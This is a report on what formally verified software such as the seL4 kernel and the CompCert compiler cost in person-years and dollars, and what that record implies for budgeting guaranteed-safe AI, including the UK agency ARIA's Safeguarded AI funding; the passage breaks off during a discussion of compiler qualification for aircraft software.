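# What formally verified systems have cost, and how to budget for guaranteed-safe AI from that record

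## What a verification budget pays for

Formal verification means proving, with a computer checking every step, that a system satisfies a precise statement of what it should do. Most programmers instead test their code on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof covers every input. A few substantial programs now have such proofs, including seL4, a microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system), and CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. These proofs took years of specialist work. Since 2023 several AI researchers have proposed that powerful AI systems should come with comparable guarantees, and a British research agency has backed one version of the idea with £59m. Anyone who wants to fund, sell or dismiss such a guarantee needs an estimate of its cost, and most of the hard evidence is what earlier projects spent.

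### One small function, five clauses

Suppose a company wants a proof that its function `sort` works. The function takes a list of integers A and returns a list R with the same integers in increasing order. Before anyone can prove anything, "works" has to become a specification, the precise mathematical statement of required behaviour. Gernot Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, builds one up a clause at a time:

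1. R is a list of integers.
2. R is as long as A.
3. R is in order, each element at least as large as the one before it.
4. Every element of R occurs in A.

With only the first three clauses, a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Clause 4 rules that out. But given [1, 0, 1], a function could still return [0, 0, 1], so Heiser adds a fifth clause:

5. Every integer occurs in R exactly as often as it occurs in A.

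Heiser, one of the researchers who built seL4, declined to write clause 5 in formal notation because he feared getting it wrong. His caution was reasonable, since he made a mistake in the easier part. He says that clauses 1 to 4 are enough when all the numbers in A are different, but those clauses still allow wrong outputs. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [1, 1, 1] has the right length, is in order and contains only numbers from the input. A checker would correctly accept a proof that a useless function that produces such outputs meets all four clauses.

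Each new clause in the specification makes the proof longer, even though the code stays the same. The statement "we verified this function" is therefore little help in estimating the cost. Proving clauses 3 and 5 for all inputs establishes functional correctness, which means that the code behaves as specified in every case. A vendor who proved only that `sort` never reads outside its own memory could also call it formally verified, but would have done much less work.

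### Where the labour goes

The five clauses describe a result but not how to reach it, while the C code moves integers in memory. A refinement proof connects such levels by showing that a more detailed description, such as code, does nothing that a more abstract one forbids.

Systems that keep data between calls also need invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every operation. For a telephone directory that stays sorted, "the list is in order" is an invariant. Someone has to prove that inserting a name, deleting a name and every other operation preserve it. Since this must be done for each invariant, the number of cases to prove is the number of operations multiplied by the number of invariants.

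People write these proofs with two kinds of tool. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a specialist writes the argument and the program checks it. In solver-based verification, with tools such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, the programmer annotates the code and a solver proves most of the steps. Writing the annotations also takes skill. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) lists loop invariants and termination conditions among the hints a Dafny user may have to supply. Heiser considers solvers relatively cheap where they work, but very limited in the complexity of specification they can handle.

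Checking a finished proof costs almost nothing, and the checker can be simple. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for the MetaMath proof system that is 300 lines of Python. Finding valid proofs is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, and past projects paid specialists to search for them. Because checking a proof is easier than finding one, a buyer can accept a proof from an untrusted author, human or machine, provided the checker is sound and the specification is right.

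### The items on the bill

Projects usually report proof effort in person-years, each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. To convert this effort to money, an estimator multiplies it by a loaded rate, the full cost of a person-year including overheads. The usual measure of code size is the source line, which excludes blank lines and comments. The proof-to-code ratio is lines of proof divided by lines of code verified. Heiser calls it "a meaningless metric" because, as `sort` illustrates, a more ambitious specification raises the ratio even when the code stays the same.

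A verification budget pays for more than proof. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything assumed to be correct, such as the specification, the hardware model, the proof checker and any unverified code. A finished proof may still need qualification, which is a regulator's or customer's acceptance that a tool or component may count as evidence of safety.

| Item | What the money buys | For the sorting function |
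|---|---|---|
| Specification | Writing the statement and finding out whether it is the right one | Noticing that clauses 1 to 4 let [1, 1, 1] through |
| Tools and libraries | Setting up the prover; reusable theory | General facts about lists and fixed-size machine integers |
| Proof | Finding invariants and arguments that the checker accepts | Showing that the code meets clauses 3 and 5 on every input |
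| Code changes made for the proof | Rewriting code into a form that people can reason about, and recovering lost speed | Swapping an intricate algorithm for a plainer one |
| Review of the trusted base | Examining what the proof assumes | Asking whether the compiler and processor behave as modelled |
| Qualification | Evidence and audits for an outside authority | Paperwork, if `sort` is to run in an aircraft |
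| Upkeep | Repairing the proof after changes | Proving again once somebody adds descending order |

It is often unclear which of these a published total includes. For seL4, Heiser counts 11 person-years for the verification itself, excluding reusable libraries. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives 20, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, gives about 27.

A project that uses AI agents also needs budget lines for computing and for supervision cost, the human time spent directing and checking agents that write code or proofs.

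### What a guaranteed-safe AI system would add

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a checkable guarantee, relative to a model of the world, that they meet a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies the quantitative guarantee. Ideally this is a proof certificate. If that isn't possible, it is a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as computation increases.

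`sort` needed no world model because its specification relates inputs to outputs. "Never injure a patient" also depends on what happens in a hospital after the system produces its output, so somebody has to model the hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would give. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts are higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law are higher still. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that hand-written models of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem may never be accurate enough. They suggest using machine learning to generate those models. The budget would then include domain scientists, data collection, auditors and people to watch at run time for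 signs that the model no longer fits.

The world model must be very accurate. In an example from the same paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then satisfies the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, an error rate of one in a thousand guarantees only about 37%, while one in a million guarantees 99.9%. More proof labour can't raise that guarantee, because the errors are in the model.

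Safety specifications run along a similar scale, from hand-written rules for limited properties to a complete encoding of everything humans might want. At the modest end, control engineers routinely specify that a robot must avoid collisions or that a drone must stay inside a safe region. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, or a reliable way to extract what the chatbot "believes", and also a way to settle cases where people disagree about harm. Dalrymple and colleagues further ask that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, which was not needed to specify how a microkernel allocates memory.

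Of the three components, the verifier most resembles work that people have already paid for. The paper describes formal verification as often hard even for relatively simple programs, and expresses hope that progress in machine learning will make it substantially easier.

Tegmark and Omohundro make a more radical proposal. They would deploy only proof-carrying code, which is software that supplies a formal proof of its own compliance, on hardware that can't run anything else. They expect that such code will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code. The work has four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code and generating the proof. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. Tegmark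 and Omohundro call the last two the "really hard steps", and they cite the "gargantuan effort" behind seL4 as the reason AI has to take them over. A buyer would also pay for new chips, tamper detection and a global industry standard to enforce the rule.

They say that provable infrastructure justifies "possibly large amounts of expense", and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, against world output of about $105 trillion in 2023. Those figures concern the value of survival, so they can't be used to estimate the cost of verification.

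### ARIA's £59 million

Tegmark and Omohundro cite an estimate that the world spent less than $150m on AI safety research in 2023. One funder is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that checks another AI system's behaviour against a world model and a safety specification. The goal was to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. The programme had three technical areas, each meant to rebut a sceptical claim. The work on tooling was meant to rebut the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, and the work on applications the claim that nobody would use the results. The machine learning work was meant to rebut the claim that training a provably compliant system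 would not be economically competitive.

ARIA published the split across separate calls for proposals, all titled *Safeguarded AI*. The calls covered applications (August 2024), software and interfaces (February 2025), machine learning (April 2025), and how society sets and governs the specifications (undated here). Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives the sum for theory.

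| Part of the programme | Announced sum | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | Continued |
| Tooling: software backend and human–computer interfaces | £14.2m | Continued, with wider scope |
| Tooling: sociotechnical work, first phase | £3.4m | Continued |
| Machine learning: grants to write proposals | £1m | Paid for up to five teams |
| Machine learning: main award | £18m | Cancelled; money moved to tooling |
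| Applications: pilots | £5.4m | Allowed to finish |
| Applications: full products | £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same call) | Cancelled |

These come to about £54m of the £59m. Cancellation therefore hit nearly half of the money that ARIA had announced.

ARIA first dropped the programme's largest single award, of £18m. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded expectations for a year, so many of the capabilities the £18m was meant to buy would probably arrive without it. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA then ended its planned call for full products in areas such as energy and transport, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had taken over as director, and the revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded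 AI* (2026), confirmed that the £18m had moved into tooling. It also gave a political reason for the change, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

Cybersecurity became the first application. The ARIA call of May 2026 offers £20m for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Each team gets roughly £2.5m to £3.5m, typically for two to four people, and may budget an average of up to £200,000 for computing in each eight-week sprint. The earliest starters have fifteen months, or about eight sprints, so they could budget up to £1.6m for computing, which is between 46% and 64% of an award. ARIA also set aside £2m to £3m, or 10–15% of the fund, for an independent team to attack the results, because a specification may be incomplete and assumptions may fail in use.

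Two years earlier, ARIA had deliberately excluded verified software because the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. The change moves the spending closer to work like seL4 and CompCert, and further from world models of grids and hospitals, for which those projects offer little guidance.

The programme still has a headline budget of £59m and is due to end in late 2027. But the announced sums for the redirected £18m, the new £20m and the parts that survived add up to £65.5m, so either some of them overlap or ARIA does not expect to spend them all in full. The cybersecurity call stayed open through the autumn. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as a cut-off, and in November ARIA was still promising on its funding page to name the first successful teams "in the coming months".

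### Two readings of the same history

Whether guarantees of this kind are affordable at scale is still an open question. The old projects can be read as evidence that they aren't. A kernel of under ten thousand lines took more than a decade of skilled labour, so a system a hundred times larger looks hopeless, and a world model worse. Heiser saw "a snowball's chance in hell" that automatic provers would soon verify something as complex as seL4, but his remark dates from April 2025 and concerned solvers, not AI agents that write proofs for a proof assistant.

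On the opposite reading, AI-assisted proving has made past costs irrelevant. Kleppmann predicts that verification will become vastly cheaper, and ARIA is putting £20m into much the same hypothesis. A machine can try proofs faster than any specialist could, and the checker rejects the invalid ones.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the total cost went to proof, and whether the other costs would fall along with it. Suppose, for illustration, that proof makes up 70% of a budget and AI cuts that part to a tenth. If the other costs stay the same, the total falls to 37% of what it was. Even if proofs were free, 30% would remain, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move into that remaining work, starting with the specification.

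## The seL4 effort record

seL4's builders published what they spent, task by task, so it is possible to see how much of at least one verification bill went to proof. They worked in Sydney, at the University of New South Wales and at NICTA, a research institute funded by the Australian government. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, list the effort from the first prototype to the security proofs of 2012. People had often quoted an older figure of about 25 person-years. In 2015 Toby Murray, one of the paper's authors, told the seL4 mailing list to treat the 2014 paper as authoritative instead.

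### What the team had proved by July 2009

seL4 runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a single bug can damage anything on the machine. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It manages threads, memory and messages between programs, and it controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that a program must hold before it can use a resource. Device drivers run outside the kernel, apart from one for the timer.

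The team described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification, an executable specification and the C code. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run. The executable specification requires it to search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready thread. The C code implements that search with pointers and arrays. One refinement proof connects the abstract specification to the executable one, and a second connects the executable specification to the C code.

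The kernel programmers built a prototype in Haskell, a high-level functional language, and a translator automatically turned it into the executable specification, a set of definitions for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They then rewrote the prototype in C, because Haskell needs supporting software much larger than the kernel itself.

Both proofs were complete by July 2009. Together they show that the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows. *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (Klein, 2010) explains that the kernel therefore has no buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or memory leaks. The proofs assume that the C compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache handling and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct. *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, excludes the start-up code and counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines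 of C as verified.

### The ledger, item by item

| Task | Person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 2 | Rough estimate |
| C implementation | 0.2 | Rough estimate |
| General frameworks, tools and libraries | 9 | Rough estimate |
| Abstract specification | 0.3 | Rough estimate |
| Executable specification | 0.2 | Rough estimate |
| First refinement proof | 8 | Rough estimate |
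| Second refinement proof | 3 | Rough estimate |
| **Subtotal: kernel and correctness proof** | **22.7** | |
| Proof of an optimised path for messages | 0.4 | Weekly count |
| Security proofs | 4.1 | Weekly count |
| Binary verification | 2 | Rough estimate |
| System-configuration specification and proof | 2 | Weekly count |
| **Total** | **31.2** | |

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the correctness work took 20.5. The two refinement proofs took 11 of the combined 22.7 person-years (48%), tools and libraries took 40%, and writing the kernel took 10%. Specifications took only 2%, but that figure is probably too low, because the team kept correcting them during the proofs and may have recorded that time as proof effort.

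For the items marked "weekly count", the researchers counted each contributor's effort week by week. Klein and colleagues call the other figures "rough, conservative estimates". The weekly count covers only 6.5 of the 31.2 person-years and none of the 2009 proof, which is the part people usually quote. The table also leaves out an analysis of the kernel's worst-case response times, a proof about the program that sets up a system at start-up, and general upkeep of the proofs after 2009.

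The team's early forecast was close to the later figure of 20.5 person-years. In 2005, *OS Verification -- Now!*, by Tuch, Klein and Heiser, estimated that verifying L4, the kernel family to which seL4 belongs, would take about 20 person-years including tools. They had just finished a pilot on about 5% of an existing L4 kernel, which took 1.5 person-years and 14,000 lines of specification and proof. Multiplying by twenty would have given 30 person-years, but the pilot included one-off work such as choosing a method. The close match is only limited evidence of accurate forecasting, because the later figure is a rough estimate by people who knew the forecast, and they had meanwhile designed a new kernel with verification in mind.

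### Why the first refinement cost more than the second

About 80% of the effort in the first refinement, or 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. The other 1.6 person-years went into showing that the two specifications correspond.

The scheduler's queues, for example, are doubly linked lists, in which every element points to the next one and the one before. The invariant is that all the back links are correct and every element is a thread. The team had to show that the whole kernel preserves this invariant, not just the few functions that add and remove threads, because any code that writes through a pointer could accidentally corrupt a list.

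Optimisations add more invariants. The queues exist only to make the search fast. They duplicate information in the thread states, so someone has to prove that the two always match. Some invariants also fail briefly, for example halfway through inserting a thread into a list. To keep other code from running at such moments, the designers let the kernel respond to interrupts only at a few chosen points.

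Breaking the kernel into independent modules would have reduced this work, but Heiser, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, thinks that seL4 can't be divided that way. He describes a microkernel as "the black gunk that's left" after the easy parts are removed. If he is right, seL4's effort per line would usually overstate the effort needed to verify software that can be divided into modules.

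The second proof took less effort than the first, largely because it could build on the first proof's invariants. The programmers deliberately kept the Haskell prototype close to the eventual C, so the first proof already contained about 90% of the invariants, and the team's framework for C let them reuse these without proving any on the C code itself. Zhang, Klein and colleagues add in *Simulation Modeling of a Large-Scale Formal Verification Process* (2012) that this reduction in effort depended on the invariants having stabilized, and might not have been possible if the C proof had started too early. An estimate for verifying C code based only on the second proof's 3 person-years leaves out the 8 person-years of earlier work it depended on.

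### What the later proofs added

The first security proof shows that a program can't change anything it has no authority to change, a property called integrity, and can't acquire authority without permission. Because the C code refines the abstract specification, the team could prove these properties about the much simpler specification and know that they held for the code. The proof took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C would have needed ten times as much effort.

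Confidentiality, meaning that a program can't read or infer what it shouldn't, took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went to preparation. Refinement doesn't automatically preserve this property. If the specification lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, an implementation could satisfy the specification and still leak a secret by basing the choice on that secret. The team therefore removed such free choices from the abstract specification and repaired the existing proofs, which took 18.5 person-months. Changing the scheduler took 1.8, and the confidentiality proofs took 20.4.

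Binary verification showed that the machine code behaves as the C code does, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Automatic solvers did much of the proving, but two people still spent a total of about 2 person-years over 20 months building the method. The last 2 person-years went into a formal language for describing which program holds which capabilities, and a proof connecting that language to the abstract specification.

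### What the proofs found

The first refinement led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half of them fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier.

Before the C proof was fully under way, student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code. The proof exposed 144 more. None was a flaw in an algorithm, since the first refinement had already dealt with those. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated when the specification changed. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, but the code checked for zero. Simple mistakes like these were often enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

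The second proof took 3 person-years and found 144 defects, or about one person-week per defect. That would be a lot of effort for finding bugs alone, but the proof also ruled out any further departure from the specification in the code it covered. The 16 defects found earlier, through student projects, don't show how systematic testing would have compared.

Later stages found far fewer problems. Verifying the optimised message path exposed a few defects that occurred only in rare cases, and the extra checks needed to fix them raised the time for a one-way message from 224 to 259 processor cycles. Further optimisation brought it down to 227. The security proofs uncovered routes by which information could pass between programs, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years, but found no coding errors. The team closed one of these routes by changing the scheduler and dealt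 with the others by setting conditions that anyone configuring a secure system must meet. Binary verification found no compiler bugs that affected the kernel.

### From person-years to dollars

Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 a line for the whole 22.7 person-years. They expect that a similar kernel would need 2 person-years to write and 6 to verify, which they price at $127 a line. The loaded rate behind these figures is the cost per line, times the number of lines, divided by the person-years:

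- Original project: $362 × 8,700 ÷ 22.7 ≈ $139,000
- Repeat: $127 × 8,700 ÷ 8 ≈ $138,000

The two figures agree, so the team evidently used the same rate for both. The original project comes to about $3.15m and the repeat to about $1.1m. The original cost works out to $362 a line across all 8,700 lines, or $420 a line if only the 7,500 verified lines are counted.

The paper's other price, $78 a line for the security proofs, doesn't match a rate of $139,000 a person-year. Over 8,700 lines, it implies about $165,000 a person-year, whereas $139,000 would give $65 a line. The team may have used a higher rate or divided by a smaller line count. About 7,300 lines would account for the difference.

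In 2010 Klein had published much higher costs for the same proof. He gave $700 a line for 25 person-years, which included exploratory work and models the team later dropped, and just under $350 a line for the 12 person-years spent verifying the kernel itself. The first figure implies about $244,000 per person-year. The headline cost per line fell by almost half between the two papers, but the effort fell by only 9%, so most of the drop came from a lower cost per person-year. Both papers use a plain dollar sign, which could mean US or Australian dollars because the institute was Australian. It is safer to copy the person-years and apply a current local rate.

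The $362 a line includes the 9 person-years spent on tools, and would be about $218 without them. Heiser's blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) adds to the confusion by giving the cost as less than $400 a line and saying that this excludes one-off spending on tools and libraries.

The $127 figure is a favourable forecast. It assumes that the tools already exist, and in 2010 Klein gave the forecast as "10, maybe 8" person-years with the same team doing the work. Klein and colleagues also relied on it when they claimed that verified software costs only about twice as much as ordinary software. They compared the 8 person-years with an estimate of 4 from SLOCCount, a program that predicts effort from the number of lines of code. Their own programmers had written seL4 in 2.2 person-years, so a verified repeat would cost nearly four times as much as the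 original programming.

### Eleven person-years or twenty

Papers often summarise the seL4 proof as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Heiser's figure of 11 person-years excludes the reusable libraries. He pairs it with 165,000 lines because he also excludes automatically generated proofs. The researchers are partly to blame for the error in the common summary, since the Trustworthy Systems page describes all 200,000 lines as "manually written".

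The choice matters to anyone who budgets from the length of a proof. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) studied nine projects connected with seL4 and found that effort rose linearly with lines of proof. A planned proof of 60,000 lines would take 4 person-years at the rate from Heiser's figures (15,000 lines a person-year), but 6 at the rate from the misquoted pair (10,000). Using the project's 2014 count of 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications could cause a larger error. That count includes later work, so dividing it by the effort up to 2009 would greatly overstate the team's productivity.

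For effort, though, 20 person-years is the better starting point for some buyers. A team that can reuse existing libraries might reasonably start from 11, but a team that has to build its own tools will need something like the other 9 as well. The table below estimates the cost of a kernel of seL4's size using each figure in circulation, at the rates implied by the 2014 and 2010 papers.

| Person-years | What the figure covers | At $139,000 | At $244,000 |
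|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Forecast for verifying a similar kernel with existing tools | $0.8m | $1.5m |
| 8 | The same, plus writing the kernel | $1.1m | $2.0m |
| 11 | seL4's two refinement proofs | $1.5m | $2.7m |
| 20.5 | Those proofs, the specifications and the tools | $2.8m | $5.0m |
| 22.7 | All of that, plus writing the kernel | $3.2m | $5.5m |
| 25 | The older total, with exploratory work | $3.5m | $6.1m |
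| 31.2 | Everything in the 2014 ledger | $4.3m | $7.6m |

The highest effort figure is more than nine times the lowest. Kleppmann's 20 person-years is the correctness total, rounded down. ARIA's figure of about 27 person-years isn't in the effort record, but 22.7 plus the 4.1 for the security proofs is 26.8.

Murray was responding to another misreading, a 2012 article's claim that building a system this way costs 25 times as much as building one with no verification or testing. He thought the figure probably came from the old total of 25 person-years, and recalled an estimate that a simple kernel takes about one person-year to write. In the 2014 figures, the kernel and its correctness proof together took about ten times as much effort as the kernel alone.

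### The comparison with $1,000 a line

Klein and colleagues argue that their proof was cheap for what it delivered. They compare it with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, whose assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. They say that EAL6 costs $1,000 a line by an industry rule of thumb, and that even EAL7 doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code. At the EAL6 price, certifying seL4 would have cost $8.7m. Their first paper on the proof, in 2009, misprinted the rule as $10,000 a line, which would put the total at $87m. They corrected this in 2014, calling it "an embarrassing typo", but older comparisons may still use the wrong figure.

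Klein's 2010 paper cites Hart's *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (2004) as the source of the rule. Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sold a high-assurance operating system called INTEGRITY, and he argued in the paper against using Linux in military radios. The evidence is one sentence, in which he wrote that the costs of "such validations" approach $1,000 a line, and he gave no breakdown. He had just mentioned two such validations, a completed one of INTEGRITY against flight-safety standards and a certification to EAL6 or EAL7 that was still in progress. A high figure helped his case, because it made a kernel with hundreds of thousands of lines look impossible to certify.

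It is also unclear what the $1,000 covered. Hart mentioned only validation, but Heiser, in a 2016 post, described it as the full cost of design, implementation, validation, evaluation and certification. If Heiser is right, the figure includes work that the seL4 total does not, since the team's 22.7 person-years produced a kernel and a proof but no certificate.

Klein conceded in 2010 that the comparison was "not entirely fair", because the Common Criteria mostly concern security properties and verification is only one part of certification. But he argued that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part. He has a good case about how strong the guarantee is, because seL4's proof covers the code itself. INTEGRITY reached an enhanced EAL6, but its proof covered a hand-written model of the kernel, which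 people connected to the code by careful informal argument.

The case on cost is weaker. seL4 cost about $5.5m less than the $8.7m figure at the 2014 price, but only $2.6m less at Klein's 2010 price. For seL4 to remain cheaper with a certificate, the evaluators' fees, documents and audits would have to cost less than that difference, and the seL4 record includes no figure for any of them.

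## The CompCert effort record and the cost of qualification

CompCert took far less effort to prove than seL4. Its reported effort was about 3 person-years in 2009 and 6 by the end of 2015, compared with 20.5 for seL4's correctness proof and tools. Much of the difference comes from the way a compiler divides into stages. Neither CompCert figure includes the work of getting a regulator to accept the compiler as safety evidence, which did not succeed for aircraft software until 2026.

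### What the theorem promises

A compiler can silently turn a correct program into incorrect machine code, an error called miscompilation. A proof about the C source then doesn't apply to the machine code that runs. The seL4 team addressed this by checking the machine code of one kernel. CompCert's developers proved the compiler itself correct, so their result covers every program it compiles.

The theorem in *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) is roughly that if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, the compiled code's observable behavior is one the C source allows. Observable behavior means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, crashes or runs forever. For example, if a program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "f" and the other "g", C doesn't fix which runs first, so both "fg" and "gf" are allowed. Code compiled by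 CompCert always prints "gf", which satisfies the theorem.

The theorem does not cover programs whose behaviour C leaves undefined. If a programmer writes to the third element of a two-element array, the compiled program may finish normally or overwrite its own return address. A buyer therefore needs separate evidence that the source contains no such errors. The theorem also holds when the compiler fails to produce code. As Xavier Leroy (2009) points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, so ordinary testing is still needed to show that CompCert is useful.

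### One proof for each pass

CompCert compiles a program in passes, each of which makes a limited change. In 2009 the verified part had 14 passes, which translated a large subset of C through 8 intermediate languages into PowerPC assembly code. Leroy gave every language a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do, and proved that each pass preserves the program's behaviour.

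The usual method is called simulation. The prover first defines which states of the original program match which states of the translated one. Suppose state S matches state S′, and the original program moves from S to T in one step. The prover must show that the translated program can move from S′ to some state T′ that matches T, with the same inputs and outputs on the way. If the starting states also match, the two programs continue to match for the whole run.

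The hard part is finding the right definition of "match". The pass called register allocation takes a program that may use any number of temporary variables and fits them into the processor's few registers and some slots in memory. Leroy required a variable to have the same value as its assigned location only if the program may still read that value. Requiring this of every variable would be too strict, because two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. With Leroy's definition, the rest of the proof was routine.

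He also avoided part of the proof. Good methods for deciding which variables share a register are hard to prove correct, so CompCert runs an unproved one and passes its result to a small, proved checker. If the checker finds two conflicting variables in the same register, compilation stops. An estimator can look for the same saving wherever an answer is easier to check than to find.

Joining the passes costs almost nothing. If two passes each preserve behaviour, so does the pair.

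### Why the kernel took more work

seL4's invariants had to hold across the whole kernel, whereas in CompCert a definition of matching states concerns one pass, and a new pass mostly leaves the other proofs alone. Each pass took 1,500 to 3,000 lines of Coq (now Rocq). At the project's average of 14,000 lines a person-year, that is about six to eleven weeks of one person's work, not counting shared libraries.

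A compiler is also easier to reason about. It reads one input and produces one output, and no interrupt changes its data partway through. Leroy could write it in Coq's own programming language and prove properties of it directly, without the separate proof about C code that seL4 needed for its second refinement.

The passes aren't fully independent, because they share a model of memory. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a project to speed up how CompCert copies small blocks of data, which required a new analysis, new proofs and changes to the memory model. Before estimating a change at so many weeks per pass, it's worth checking whether it affects something that all the passes use.

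### From three person-years to six

| | Figures published in 2009 | Figures published in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 3 person-years | 6 person-years |
| Lines of Coq | 42,000, without blanks and comments | 100,000 |
| Lines per person-year | 14,000 | 16,700 |
| Passes with a simulation proof | 14 | 15 |
| Processor families | PowerPC | PowerPC, ARM and 32-bit x86 |
| Breakdown | 14% compiler, 10% semantics, 76% proof | None |

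Leroy's 3 person-years, spread over about five years, cover the whole Coq development, including writing the verified part of the compiler. His 42,000 lines contain roughly 5,900 lines of compiler and 31,900 of proof, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The ratio for seL4 is above 20 to 1, but the two are not comparable because a line of Coq's programming language usually does more than a line of C. Leroy also mentions "an additional 10000 lines" of shared infrastructure, and it is unclear whether the 42,000 already include them. If they don't, the rate rises from 14,000 to about 17,000 lines per person-year.

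The later figures describe a larger compiler. The number of proved passes hardly changed, but the proofs more than doubled in length, so the number of passes is a poor measure of size. CompCert's release notes list the additions made in the meantime: more of the C language, floating-point arithmetic (2012), 64-bit integers and a new register allocator (2013), a verified parser (2014) and a verified type checker (2015). Leroy and colleagues attribute the 6 person-years to the proof, so the figure presumably leaves out the debugging support and packaging that make the compiler a commercial product.

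AbsInt, the German company that sells CompCert, still gives six person-years and 100,000 lines on its web page *The structure of CompCert*. Since 2015 the compiler has gained support for 64-bit processors and the RISC-V processor family, along with other features, so the six person-years can't be combined with the size of the current code. Neither total is known to come from a weekly count like the one behind some of seL4's figures, and neither comes with a money value.

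### Where the bugs were

In 2009 Leroy listed what users still had to trust: the formal semantics of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, the tools that turn Coq code into a running compiler, and Coq itself. Much of the parsing is verified in later releases, but preprocessing, some steps between parsing and compilation, assembling and linking are still unverified.

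*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes errors in these areas. One test program has a global array `t` of three bytes and a local array `t` of four, then declares another array with the size of `t`. The new array should get four bytes, but CompCert looked up the global `t` and allocated three. The proved passes would preserve that mistake.

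Other bugs were at the output end of the compiler. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) reports that CompCert printed one rarely used instruction in the wrong order. Two other operations overwrote registers that the formal model of the processor wrongly treated as unchanged, although the proof itself was valid.

Coq has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally exploit one in a way that hid a faulty optimisation. A review of the trusted base should therefore focus on the language models and the unverified code at both ends of the compiler. Even with these gaps, CompCert is much more reliable than ordinary compilers. Berard and Kreckel cite tests on randomly generated programs in which its bug rate was orders of magnitude lower.

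Compiling a verified kernel with a verified compiler doesn't automatically produce a verified system. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser's explanation that compiling seL4 with CompCert would leave a gap, because the two proofs use different logics and may make different assumptions about C. Closing that gap would be an additional cost.

### The doubt in 2015

A manufacturer that uses a qualified tool can claim certification credit, which means the tool replaces some of the evidence the manufacturer would otherwise have to produce. For aircraft software, the main standard is DO-178C, with companion documents on tools (DO-330) and formal methods (DO-333). The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on the damage it could do. AdaCore, which sells programming tools, explains that the levels run from TQL-5, for a tool that can only miss an error, to TQL-1, for a tool, such as a compiler, that can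 insert an error into the most critical software.

Manufacturers already had an alternative, which was to switch off the compiler's optimisations, review the assembly code by hand and test the final program. This was expensive, but regulators knew the method.

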